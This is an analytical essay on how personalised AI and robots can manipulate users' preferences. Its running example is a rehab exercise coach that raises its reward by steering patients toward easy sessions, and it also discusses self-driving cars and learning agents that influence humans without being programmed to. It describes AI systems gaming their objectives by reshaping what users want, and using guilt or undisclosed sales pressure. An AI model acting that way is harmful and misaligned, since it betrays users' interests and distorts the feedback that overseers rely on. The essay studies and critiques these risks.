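Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation, and they think drawing that line requires considering people's meta-preferences. They also separate preferences about the outcome of a change from preferences about the method, which they call preference-change preferences. A hip patient might be glad to come to enjoy hard sessions through practice, but object to being tricked into enjoying them.

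Ashton and Franklin argue that an analysis of causes cannot replace this information. A robot that gets someone to like exercise has changed a preference just as much as one that puts someone off it. The first change is usually welcome because many people who dislike exercise wish they liked it. Ashton and Franklin suggest that software which can predict how a recommendation will change its user should ask for consent before making it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about content in advance. The coach could tell its user that a week of easy sessions may make them less keen on hard ones, and ask whether they mind. Its makers would need a fair estimate of the effect for it to do this.

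Relying on permission lets the line between assistance and manipulation differ from person to person, which helps when a product has many users. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18% of survey respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, and many of them wanted the decision left to the human. The rest did not necessarily welcome influence, and respondents were describing AI in general, not a coach they had brought home to help them exercise more, so a developer can't assume that a particular user would accept or reject influence.

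This criterion has a weakness because meta-preferences can change too. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could alter what its users are willing to permit, and then change their preferences with permission. They do not know how easy this would be. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But they also say that a chronic illness can change a meta-preference, and a major operation might do the same. The permission a patient gave before surgery could then be out of date for reasons unrelated to the robot.

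A meta-preference may also be weak. Someone may vaguely wish they liked hard exercise while strongly disliking it. Franklin and colleagues say a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one, but give no rule for weighing the two.

### Incentives, intent and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and explain the problems with each without settling on one definition. They are mainly concerned with systems that learn to manipulate people without being designed to.

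In their terms, a system has an incentive to change people if doing so increases its reward in training. The coach has this incentive because it earns 14 more points by making the user want easy sessions. A system might not act on an incentive, for example because its training was too short or its data too limited. The presence of an incentive is also not enough to tell good influence from bad. Software that chooses the order of maths exercises would be useless without an incentive to change what pupils believe.

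Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Intent in this sense doesn't require feelings, malice or self-awareness. One of the more exact definitions they discuss is Henry Ashton's, which was inspired by criminal law. It has four conditions: the system has alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

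One version of the exercise coach plans all 84 evenings using a model in which seven easy sessions in a row change what the user wants. By Ashton's definition, this coach intends to change the user, because it could suggest hard sessions instead, its model predicts the change, it can tell from the user's behaviour whether the change has happened, and the change earns it points.

The other version has no such model and suggests whichever session has gone better lately. One week the user catches a cold and fails several hard sessions, so the software switches to easy ones. Seven evenings later, the user has come to want easy sessions and completes 90% of them, so the software keeps suggesting them. The user has changed in the same way as with the first version, but this software did not predict the change and so did not intend it.

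Engineers could tell the two apart by changing the facts. If easy sessions never changed what the user wanted, suggesting them every evening would earn 84 × 0.5 = 42 points, compared with 58.8 for hard sessions. A planner with this information would suggest the hard session from the first evening, while the simpler software would begin as before. Carroll and colleagues think interventions of this kind could help measure intent, but they warn that many systems, including language models, do not hold their model of the world in a form engineers can easily read.

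If manipulation always requires intent, the simpler coach has not manipulated anyone. A company that records only cases of manipulation would then record nothing, even though the patient lost a wish they wanted to keep. If intent doesn't matter at all, the definition becomes too broad. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that does something covert and harmful once, while trying out actions, and does not repeat it.

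Several writers have looked for a position in between. Andriella and colleagues use the term "unintentional manipulation" for influence that emerges as a by-product of long personalised interaction. The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation by the manipulator's carelessness about whether the method shows people any reason to do what the manipulator wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the related option of attributing the wrong to a designer who did not take enough care to avoid manipulative methods.

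The phrase "unintended manipulation" is useful when reasonable care would have prevented the harm. Naming the harm means that somebody at the company can be responsible for looking for it. The harm stops being an accident once the maker has seen the success rate for easy sessions climb, knows this may mean that the users have changed, and chooses to leave the software alone.

Harm, one of the four parts, depends on a comparison. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. Suppose that an easy session does half as much for recovery as a hard one, and that a patient without a robot would manage the hard session on two evenings in five. Over the programme, that patient would complete 84 × 0.4 = 33.6 hard sessions. A coach that suggests only easy sessions earns 72.8 points, and its sessions do as much for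 recovery as 36.4 hard ones. That is more than the patient would achieve without a robot, but less than the 58.8 hard sessions completed with a coach that suggests only those.

The coach that steered its user towards easy sessions still helped compared with the inaction baseline, in which the patient has no robot. But the patient recovered less than they would have with the same coach without the steering, by more than 22 hard sessions' worth. The second comparison is fairer because the question is whether the steering was harmful, not whether the patient should have had a robot. A maker who compares its product only with having no robot could excuse a lot of manipulation.

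### Four acts of the exercise coach

The coach might influence its user in four ways. It gives a reminder at seven each evening because the user asked for one. Its designers made it show a sad face when the user stops a session early, to get people to finish. It steers the user to easy sessions because these raise satisfaction scores. And it recommends that the user buy its maker's monthly plan of video calls with a physiotherapist.

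| | Reminder the user asked for | Sad face when the user stops early | Steering to easy sessions to raise scores | Recommending a paid service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests does it serve? | The user's | The user's and the maker's | Mainly the maker's | The maker's, perhaps also the user's |
| Is it hidden? | No | No | Its purpose is | Not if the robot says who profits |
| Does it make reasoning worse? | No | Yes, through guilt or pity for a machine | Yes, the user takes it for advice about recovery | Not if the robot gives true reasons |
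| Would the user permit it? | Yes | Some users would | Not a user who wants to keep wanting hard sessions | Some users would |
| Is there an incentive to influence the user? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if sales count towards the objective |
| Is it intended? | Yes, by the user too | Yes, by the designers | Only if the software plans ahead | Yes, by the maker |
| Is it harmful? | Unlikely | Possibly, if the user stopped because of pain | Yes, compared with hard sessions | Only if the user pays for something they don't need |

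The reminder is the clearest case of assistance, but the robot still has an incentive to give it, because a user who remembers the session is more likely to earn the robot a point. Some researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm, which makes even the reminder suspect. Carroll and colleagues object that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics.

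The criteria conflict most over the sad face. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden wouldn't object to it, because it is in plain view, but someone concerned about pressure, or about emotions that don't suit the situation, would object strongly. Explaining the face to users may not help much, because emotional appeals from robots have worked even on people who knew that the robot had no feelings. The verdict could change if the user had asked the robot to do this, as people sometimes ask a friend to nag them. The face is harder to justify if the user never asked, particularly if they stopped because the hip hurt.

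Steering patients toward easy sessions fails every criterion except intent and permission, and those two could mislead a development team. If the software doesn't plan ahead, the team can truthfully say that nothing in it intends to change anyone. A patient who has come to prefer easy sessions by week twelve would probably give permission if asked, but permission is good evidence only if the user gave it before the influence began.

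Recommending the paid service is an ordinary sales pitch, and can be honest if the robot says that its maker sells the plan and whether the free programme is likely to be enough. But Andriella and colleagues point out that users may take recommendations from a robot in a therapist's or tutor's role as professional judgements, even though an algorithm generated them. After weeks of health advice from the coach, a patient may not notice that it has started selling something. The same offer would also be worse if the robot saved it for evenings when the user had just failed a session and felt discouraged.

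### Overriding a wish for the user's own good

Suppose the user told the coach on the first day to hold them to the hard session, but one evening in week three they ask for the easy one. Paternalism means overriding or steering someone's choice for their own good. The coach could do this to honor the user's earlier wish, or to protect the user's health, even if the user had never asked to be held to the hard session.

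The mildest form of paternalism is a nudge, which subtly leads people towards better choices without forcing them. For example, the coach might show the hard session first and put the easy one behind a second button. Defenders of nudges point out that something has to come first, so no arrangement is neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a passenger in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into people, but this doesn't excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, designers can't avoid influencing users through the layout of a screen, but they are still responsible for the direction they choose.

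Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of nudges, defend what they call libertarian paternalism. As Franklin and colleagues summarise it, this allows guiding people towards their own goals without coercion, material incentives or changes to those goals. Showing the hard session first meets this standard for a user who wants a full recovery, but showing the easy session first every evening does not if after a week it has changed the user's goal. The hard session would still be one button away, so the design would look like a harmless nudge. Franklin and colleagues argue that practitioners overlook this kind of change when they say they merely influence behaviour and force nobody.

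The case for holding users to an earlier wish rests largely on present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate comfort. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as having several layers, from momentary wants to practical goals, long-term commitments and values. A tired patient can want the easy session tonight and also want to walk without a stick by spring. A robot that always gives in to the momentary want also favours one preference over the other. The paper also points out that public health programmes and psychologists consider it legitimate to change some preferences, such as a smoker's for cigarettes.

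The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme example. A woman who freely decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend seems to be supporting her autonomy. Plausibly, the friend acted rightly overall, although an honest method would have been better. Philosophers call such an act pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is a real moral reason against it but something more important can outweigh that reason.

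Massimo Renzo objects that the manipulator in such a case still imposes an end on the other person, even if that end is getting her what she decided on. With a robot coach, the hip patient's earlier wish may also be the less informed one, because by week three the patient knows what recovery is like. The pain may also be a warning that the coach cannot interpret.

Small interventions can also add up. Andriella and colleagues warn that a robot that repeatedly puts a user's inferred needs above their stated wishes can gradually shift people's expectations about who should decide. Users may come to defer to the robot and lose confidence in their own abilities. In their view, an override button does not solve this if the user has few meaningful decisions left to make.

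A small survey suggests that people are no more tolerant of well-meant deception when health is at stake. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, asked 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts about two situations, one where deception would keep a frustrated older adult engaged in learning to sort pills and one where it would let a frustrated child win at Connect Four. The experts judged both cases under each of five ethical theories.

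When the adult and the child were both doing badly, the public was significantly stricter about deceiving the adult, and so were the experts under four of the five theories. When each had made only one mistake, the difference was significant under just one theory. The situations differ in the person's age as well as the risk, so risk may not fully explain the result. The result is still evidence against the idea that a health benefit is enough to justify deception.

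A user's earlier wish and a concern for their health justify different actions. If the user has recorded a wish, the coach has good reason to remind them of it once, in their own words, and then do as they ask. It is not justified in using tricks or pressure unless the user specifically agreed to them and can still call them off. Concern for health alone justifies giving accurate information and perhaps suggesting that the user talk to the physiotherapist.

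A developer can partly distinguish temptation from a change of mind by comparing what users choose in advance with what they choose in the moment. Present bias leads people to plan the harder option for later and then switch when the time comes. If a user picks the hard session every morning but asks for the easy one every evening, their earlier wish probably hasn't changed. If they pick the easy one at both times, they have probably changed their mind. The coach may have caused that change, but the user's choices wouldn't show whether it did.

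### A test a design team can write down

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and some think none exists. Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster concept, with clear cases at each end and no sharp boundary between them. Anne Barnhill says that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that makes people call an influence manipulative and asking whether such influence is a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both views. A design team can follow Barnhill's advice by writing answers to five questions about each way its robot influences people.

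1. What do we expect this to change in the user's behaviour or preferences, and would we keep it if the maker gained nothing?
2. Would we be willing for the robot to tell the user, just beforehand, what it is doing and why?
3. Does it give the user a true and relevant reason, or does it work through guilt, fear, confusion or extra effort?
4. Did the user agree to this kind of influence before it began, and can they easily stop it?
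5. If the software learned to do this by itself, would we accept it from a human coach who did it on purpose?

If the team would drop the influence once the maker stopped gaining from it, the robot should at least disclose the maker's interest. The paid service could be acceptable on that condition. If the influence works through guilt or other pressure, the team should leave it switched off unless a user has specifically asked for it. General consent to personalisation is not enough. The sad face would therefore be off by default. A "no" to the second, fourth or fifth question is a reason to remove the influence altogether. Steering users to easy sessions fails the second question, since no team would want the coach to announce that it suggests easy sessions because they raise its scores.

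The team can answer the first question only if it knows what the influence will do, but most experiments on persuasive robots last an hour or less. The questions also cover only one kind of act at a time. A single easy session after a bad night would pass all five, but the user changes only after seven in a row. So the team has to answer for the robot's policy over weeks as well as each suggestion. With a generative social robot, the team cannot list the suggestions in advance, and can only answer for the instructions and information it gives the language model.

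A team that answers these questions is judging its own product, and its main evidence will probably be engagement and acceptance figures. Andriella and colleagues point out that manipulation works through those same outcomes, so a manipulative robot can look successful.

The fourth question is hardest to answer for the people who may most need a robot's help. HRI Value Compass notes that manipulation is a particular concern with children and older adults, who may not be aware of a robot's influence. A person with dementia may be unable to give meaningful permission, or may forget having given it. A relative could answer instead, but may want the robot to keep the person busy and quiet, which the person might not have chosen.

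## Learning what the user wants without shaping the answer

To tell whether it is helping, the robot coach needs to estimate what its user wanted before it began to influence them. Most of its evidence comes from choices the coach set up, so it reflects the coach's behaviour as well as the user's wishes. *Pack It My Way* (2026), on robots that learn how people like things packed, notes that earlier studies did not isolate how the agent collecting feedback affects what people communicate.

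### What each kind of evidence assumes

When a robot asks a user to choose between two options, its software treats the chosen option as the one the user values more, allowing for some random error. But the robot decides which two options to show, in what order and in what words. People may also answer strategically. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people overrode their own judgement because they knew their answers would train a system. A hip patient might say they prefer the hard session so that the coach keeps pushing them. The software would record this meta-preference as an ordinary preference.

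A ranking of four sessions contains six pairwise comparisons. It assumes that the user applies the same standard throughout. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) warns that users can find existing ways of teaching robots unintuitive, which leads to noisy feedback. The robot also influences the ranking by choosing which sessions to include. If three of the four are easy, the ranking contains a lot of detail about easy sessions and very little about hard ones.

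Robots that learn from demonstrations usually assume that a demonstration comes close to what the person would ideally want, but people can't attend to everything at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a knife through a kitchen, who steers it well clear of the stove but not of every person. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 312 simulated tasks for testing personalised robots, treats a preference as a way of reaching a fixed goal, such as putting a mug down with its handle facing outward. The coach's goal isn't fixed in this way, because choosing the easy session also changes how far the patient recovers. A patient who has spent a week on easy sessions will also probably demonstrate an easy session, because that is what they have practised.

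People also correct robots by taking hold of an arm or by stopping a session and starting another. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned 876 corrections from 120 people into comparisons, assuming that people preferred the corrected movement to the one it replaced, but not that it was the best possible. They also used the timing of corrections, assuming that a robot's behaviour seems worse and worse to the person until they step in. The way people corrected the robot was more useful for inferring their goal, while the timing was more useful for predicting later corrections.

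The meaning of a correction therefore depends on what the robot was doing. If the patient stops a hard session that the coach was running too fast, they have shown only that they prefer the easy session to that one. A lack of corrections is even harder to interpret. A robot that looks sad when its user stops early will probably receive fewer corrections, and its software could wrongly record this as approval.

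A robot can learn from everyday behaviour, such as which sessions a user completes or skips and which settings they try. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) uses the choices people make while they explore and customise a robot's behaviour to learn which features matter to them. This requires no extra effort from users, but it assumes that they noticed the alternatives and could easily have chosen them, and a home robot has a great deal of control over both.

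### From choices to numbers

Software often converts comparisons into a reward function with the logistic model, also known as the Bradley-Terry model. Let *d* be how much more the hard session is worth to the user than the easy one. The probability that the user chooses the hard session is

P(hard) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

where exp(−*d*) means the number e raised to the power −*d*. If the two sessions are worth the same, *d* is 0 and the probability is 50%. If *d* is 2, the probability is 88%. The units mean nothing apart from the choices they predict.

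To estimate *d*, the software looks for the value that makes the recorded choices most probable. For each pair of options A and B, it adds a penalty to a total called the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(A over B) + μ₂ log P(B over A)]

If the user picked A, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they picked B, the values are reversed, and if they had no preference, both are 0.5. A choice to which the model assigned a low probability adds a large penalty to the loss. *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used this model and loss to personalise assistive robots, in simulation and with eight users.

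The formula does not specify how to value each option. Most researchers add up the reward collected during a stretch of behaviour. Others use regret, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available. The regret of taking action *a* in situation *s* is V\*(*s*) − Q\*(*s*, *a*), where V\*(*s*) is the most reward the person could still collect from *s*, and Q\*(*s*, *a*) is what they would collect by taking *a* and then acting as well as possible. The regret of a stretch is the sum over its decisions, and the model predicts that people will usually prefer the stretch with less regret.

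Suppose the hard session is 1.0 less pleasant than the easy one tonight but makes the following weeks 1.5 better. If the user chooses by summed reward for the evening, *d* is −1.0 and they have a 27% chance of choosing the hard session. If they choose by regret, the easy session falls 0.5 short of the hard one once the following weeks are counted, so *d* is 0.5 and the chance is 62%. If the software assumes summed reward when the user is choosing by regret, the software will infer that the hard session is 0.5 more pleasant tonight. It might then fail to offer the breaks and encouragement that the user needs during an unpleasant session.

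Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report earlier research in which regret fitted people's choices better. Summed reward remains popular because it is simpler to work with.

### When the robot's tone becomes part of the answer

Now suppose the coach describes both sessions every evening and the user chooses between them. Counting later benefits, the hard session is worth 0.5 more to this user, who would choose it 62% of the time without the coach's influence. But the coach describes the easy session warmly and the hard one flatly, which lowers the hard session's appeal by 1.0 at the moment of choosing. The difference in appeal becomes 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, and the share of hard sessions falls to 38%. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) models framing similarly, by adding to the value of an option that the presentation favours.

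Over 84 evenings, the user would choose the hard session about 32 times and the easy one 52 times. A learner that ignores tone fits these choices better with a value of −0.5 (a loss of 55.8) than with the true value of 0.5 (a loss of 65.8). It therefore estimates about −0.5, which has the wrong sign, and reports that the user prefers easy sessions, even though the software is working as designed.

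Adding a term *t* for the effect of tone doesn't solve the problem if the tone never varies. The choices then depend only on the sum *d* + *t*, which is −0.5 in all of these cases:

| Preference for the hard session (*d*) | Effect of tone (*t*) | Share of hard sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 38% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 38% |
| −2.0 | 1.5 | 38% |

In the last case, the robot has been talking up hard sessions to someone who strongly dislikes them. All three cases have exactly the same loss, and a thousand more evenings with the same tone would not distinguish them.

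Using a neutral tone on some evenings would let the software separate the user's own preference, *d*, from the effect of the slanted tone, *t*. Suppose the software randomly picks four evenings a week for the coach to use a neutral tone, and the coach uses its slanted tone on the other three. Over twelve weeks, the user would choose the hard session on about 30 of the 48 neutral evenings and 14 of the 36 slanted ones. The neutral evenings give *d* = log(30/18), or about 0.5. The slanted evenings give *d* + *t* = log(14/22), or about −0.5, so *t* is about −1.0.

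The slanted evenings have to be chosen at random. If the coach softened its tone whenever the user had slept badly, the effect of tone couldn't be separated from that of tiredness. But tossing a fair coin every evening would be a mistake, because over 84 evenings it gives a run of at least seven slanted evenings about 27% of the time. If such a run changes users as seven easy suggestions in a row do, the measurement itself would change more than a quarter of them. Choosing three evenings at random each week avoids this, since it can never produce more than six slanted evenings in a row.

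This method has other limits. With one patient and 48 neutral evenings, the estimate of 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.6, so even after twelve weeks the developer could not be sure of its sign. Pooling data from many patients would help measure the average effect of tone, but would help much less in establishing what this patient wants. The tone of one evening may also affect the choice on the next. *Does fare communication format matter?* (2026) randomly assigned survey respondents to one of three ways of displaying fares. Its design assumes that the version one respondent sees does not affect another's answers. That assumption is much safer for strangers than for one person's successive evenings.

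There may be no neutral tone, either. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what can be learned about preferences without one. Suppose 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If the default pulls everyone it affects in the same direction, 40% would share their data under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and the other 25% follow the default. If consistent choices reflect preferences, 53% of the customers who choose consistently prefer to share. Among all customers, between 40% and 65% prefer to share, depending on what those who follow the default prefer.

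A maker could compare patients in the same way, using one tone that favours the hard session and another that favours the easy one. The maker would learn the preferences of patients whom neither tone sways, but those patients may not be typical. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found a strong relationship between how easily the default swayed employees and whether they wanted to enrol. The patients a coach sways most easily may likewise want something different from the rest, and theirs are the preferences it is most likely to get wrong.

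Goldin and Reck's method also applies only to features of a choice that are irrelevant to what the person prefers. If the coach sounds doubtful about the hard session because its camera has detected a limp, its tone gives the user useful information and a good reason to respond to it. Neutral evenings remove the effect of tone on that night's answer, but if the coach has already led the user to want easy sessions, the user will still choose them.

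### Training people to answer as the software expects

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues addressed the gap between people and models differently, by changing people's answers to suit the model. Their participants judged pairs of routes in a computer game about a delivery vehicle. Each move subtracted one point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. After all participants had learned these rules, the researchers used three interventions to try to get some of them to judge routes by summed reward and others by regret.

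The first intervention displayed each route's summed reward or regret next to it, without telling people to use the figure. This was a proof of concept, since a real robot would not have the user's reward function and could not calculate either number. The second taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and practise judging routes by it. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

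| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantities | 39 (summed reward), 43 (regret), 42 (control) | Clear | Clear |
| Training | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Clear | None |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Small | Too small to be reliable |

People who learned to calculate regret and then learned a second game reported more trouble concentrating, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect was due to fatigue. They also tested two reworded questions in a version of the game with an element of chance, with ten people per group. Neither question reliably shifted answers towards its intended target, but one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", reliably shifted them towards regret instead. A developer who rewords a question therefore has to check how the new wording affects answers.

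The researchers also trained software on the answers and tested how well it played. It usually played better with answers from the intervention groups than with those from the control group, even when only the question had changed. The exception was in the original game, where answers from the group trained to use summed reward led to worse play. In their conclusion, the researchers credit all the training with better results, overlooking this exception.

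Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that their approach seeks to change only how a person uses their underlying reward function to answer, not the function itself. The experiments can't show whether it succeeds, because the participants' reward function was a set of game rules they had just learned, and they had no wishes of their own at stake. The results show that people can learn to express given values in another form, but a hip patient's wishes may be much less settled than the value of a coin in a game.

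For the coach, the equivalent questions would be "Which session would feel better tonight?" and "Which session is the better decision for your recovery?" With the numbers above, the patient would pick the hard session 27% of the time when asked the first question and 62% when asked the second. Software that records which question it asked could interpret either answer correctly. But a patient who hears the first question every evening for twelve weeks might get used to judging exercise by comfort, so the question would change the patient's preference as well as the answer.

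An experiment could test this by randomly assigning patients to hear the comfort question, the recovery question or neither for several weeks. Researchers would measure what the patients want before and after in ways that resemble neither question, such as recording which unfamiliar exercises they choose and what they do on evenings when the robot is off. If the questions change only how people express themselves, the three groups should have similar results on these measures, both immediately afterwards and a month later. Each group would need many more than nine or ten people.

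Some patients may have no settled preference to protect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite decades of research showing that people often answer questions without having an opinion, or form one on the spot. They propose repeating questions later, rewording them and changing the order of the options, since a genuine preference should stay the same each time. They also examined people's ratings of how harmful AI prompts were. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

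The coach could use such checks in its first week to find out whether the patient has a preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a consistent answer may still mean something unexpected, since one person may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. The checks also can't detect past influence, because a preference that the robot has changed can be as consistent as the original one.

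### Robots that get people to reveal their goals

A robot can also learn faster by steering people into situations where their next action will show what they want. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call these situations critical decision points. Their robot has a list of the person's possible goals and a model of how people pursue each one. It scores a situation by how much the predicted next action differs from goal to goal, then plans several moves ahead to find actions that lead to high-scoring situations and also help with the task.

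In one illustration, a person is making either a salad or a stew. The robot fetches ingredients and utensils that both dishes need, and lets the person choose whether to put the kale in the bowl or the pan. Suppose the robot considers the dishes equally likely, and estimates a 90% chance that someone making stew would use the pan and a 10% chance that someone making salad would. If the person uses the pan, the robot raises its estimate of the chance that the dish is stew from 50% to 90%.

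Ghose and colleagues tested the method on 30 simulated recipes that took 18.7 steps on average. With their method, the human and robot needed 0.70 extra steps to finish a dish, compared with 7.02 to 11.0 with three other methods. In two demonstrations with a real robot arm, where one of the researchers played the human, they needed one and three extra steps, compared with seven to ten with the other methods. The method also worked in a game of hide-and-seek, where the robot showed itself to make its opponent flee, then stayed out of sight and watched where the opponent went.

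In a kitchen, the robot's influence seems mild, and it makes fewer mistakes and asks fewer questions, which could particularly help people who find it hard to speak. But Ghose and colleagues assume that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same goal throughout. The simulated cooks followed recipes, so nothing the robot did could have changed what they wanted to eat.

The balance is worse for the exercise coach. One handful of kale can be almost enough to tell what dish a person is making, but the hip patient chooses the hard session only 62% of the time even with no influence. Suppose the coach thinks *d* is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5. Seeing the patient choose the hard session once raises its belief in 0.5 from 50% to only 62%. Steering the patient to a decision point can't remove this randomness, so the coach would need many probes. If the probes are easy suggestions,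 they could cause the change the coach is trying to detect. The coach could more safely ask the patient to put out the mat that both sessions need, then wait for them to choose.

A robot can also tell the user what it is trying to learn. Merker and colleagues designed one that identifies which aspects of a task the user's earlier teaching left unclear, picks comparisons that differ in those aspects, and asks the user to concentrate on them. Twelve people tried this with a simulated robot carrying coffee. Choosing the comparisons this way and explaining them each significantly improved what the robot learned, and the explanations also made answering less work.

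However, directing people's attention can limit what they reveal. Someone who thinks only about the distance between the mug and a person gives no information about how that distance trades off against other concerns. In simulations where one aspect was unclear, learning with explanations improved over the first few questions and then got worse. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features themselves. A coach that asked its user every evening to concentrate on discomfort would learn a lot about discomfort, but might also make it seem more important to the user. The user would at least know what the coach was asking about, and could object.

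### A user model that confirms itself

Once a robot acts on its estimate of a user, the evidence it gathers later tends to support that estimate. Andriella and colleagues count biased user models among the main ethical risks of personalised robots, and this feedback loop could keep such a bias in place. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar loop in language models, which learn from people's preferences while also influencing them. It argues that personalisation leaves the loop intact and only replaces one large echo chamber with a small one for each user.

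The coach that switched to easy sessions after its user caught a cold shows how this can happen. Suppose the user completed two of seven hard sessions that week, so the software estimates that hard sessions succeed 29% of the time. The true rate for a healthy user who wants hard sessions is 70%. Easy sessions succeed half the time at first, which beats 29%, so the software keeps choosing them and never collects the evidence to correct its estimate. After seven evenings the user wants easy sessions, and hard ones really would succeed only 30% of the time, so the software has made its wrong estimate roughly correct by acting on it.

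Engineers deal with this kind of error by exploring, which means sometimes trying an option the model ranks lower. If the coach suggested the hard session every seventh evening, it would have twelve chances over the programme to detect the error. A user who still wanted the hard session would complete about eight of the twelve, and one who wanted the easy session about four. In this example, the schedule would also prevent the change, because the user would never get seven easy suggestions in a row.

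Exploration lowers the maker's scores when the model is right. With a user who really prefers easy sessions, the coach scores 0.3 points instead of 0.9 on each exploratory evening. That adds up to 7.2 fewer points over twelve weeks, nearly a tenth of the total. A maker that cares mainly about its scores would be tempted to stop exploring once the model seemed reliable. Exploration also has to stay within what the physiotherapist considers safe, and it has to start early. If the coach first tried a hard session in week six, after the user had changed, the session would probably fail, and the failure would look like more proof that the model was right.

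The timing of feedback raises a similar problem. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) tested software on robot manipulation and online shopping tasks. Asking users before acting prevented early mistakes but worked poorly on its own when preferences drifted, while feedback after each action let the software adapt quickly. A robot coach would benefit from both, but its software would adapt just as readily to a drift the robot had caused. If the coach stored only its latest estimate, it would have no record of the earlier preference. It therefore needs to keep dated records of what the user said on the first day and chose on neutral evenings, whatever objective it pursues.

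## Checking whether the robot plans to influence people for its own task

Records of what a user once wanted can show that the coach has changed the user, but only afterwards. A developer can spot the risk earlier by looking at how the robot's software chooses its actions. Software that predicts people's reactions can use those reactions to complete the robot's task, even if nobody programmed it to. Most research on this concerns self-driving cars, where the effect is easy to see because a car and a human driver often need the same stretch of road.

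### Planning through another person's response

Self-driving cars traditionally predicted where other drivers would go and stayed out of their way. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave a car a model of how a human driver would respond to each of its possible actions. They learned the driver's reward function through inverse reinforcement learning and assumed the driver would respond to maximize it.

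The car's software then solves one problem inside another. If *r* is a plan for the robot and *h*(*r*) is the person's response to it, then

*h*(*r*) = the response that maximises the person's reward, given *r*

best plan = the *r* that maximises the robot's reward, given *h*(*r*)

The software uses the person's reward only in the first line, to predict what they will do. Suppose a car earns 4 points by waiting behind a driver, or 6 by merging in front if the driver brakes. The driver would lose 2 points by braking and 100 in a collision, so the software predicts that the driver will brake, and the car merges. The car would still merge if the driver lost 50 points by braking.

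Planning in this way, the car merged in front of people to slow them down or to reach its own goal faster. It blocked two lanes to get them to move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. Sadigh and colleagues had not programmed any of these manoeuvres. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, Lazar, Pedarsani and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of planning to arrange traffic more efficiently. They noted that optimising the car's reward can "implicitly *manipulate*" the human driver's actions.

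### Learning a strategy from repeated encounters

A robot can also influence someone without knowing their reward function. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to summarise each encounter as a few numbers representing the strategy the other party would use next time. The network learned which numbers were useful by predicting what would happen to the robot in the next encounter. A second component chose actions to maximise the robot's reward over many encounters.

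In one simulation, the robot had to reach a hidden target on a circle. The target moved one way if the robot had finished the previous round inside the circle, and the other way if outside. A version that maximised reward one round at a time reached the target accurately. A version that also counted reward from later rounds deliberately stopped short or overshot, which trapped the target near the robot's starting point, even though its reward function contained no bonus for influence.

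The same thing happened when two robot arms played air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last blocked, and the blocker earned a bonus for stopping shots on the left. The striker aimed left, middle and right about equally often against the one-round version of the blocker, but aimed left 41% of the time against the version that planned across rounds. That is close to the 50% maximum for a striker that never repeats a shot. The blocker's average reward rose from 1.0 to 1.15 per round.

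The full version was too brittle to play against people, because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle and missed when human shots were imperfect. The one-round version blocked 29 of 40 shots by an expert human player. The experiment therefore showed learned influence over a programmed opponent, but not over a person.

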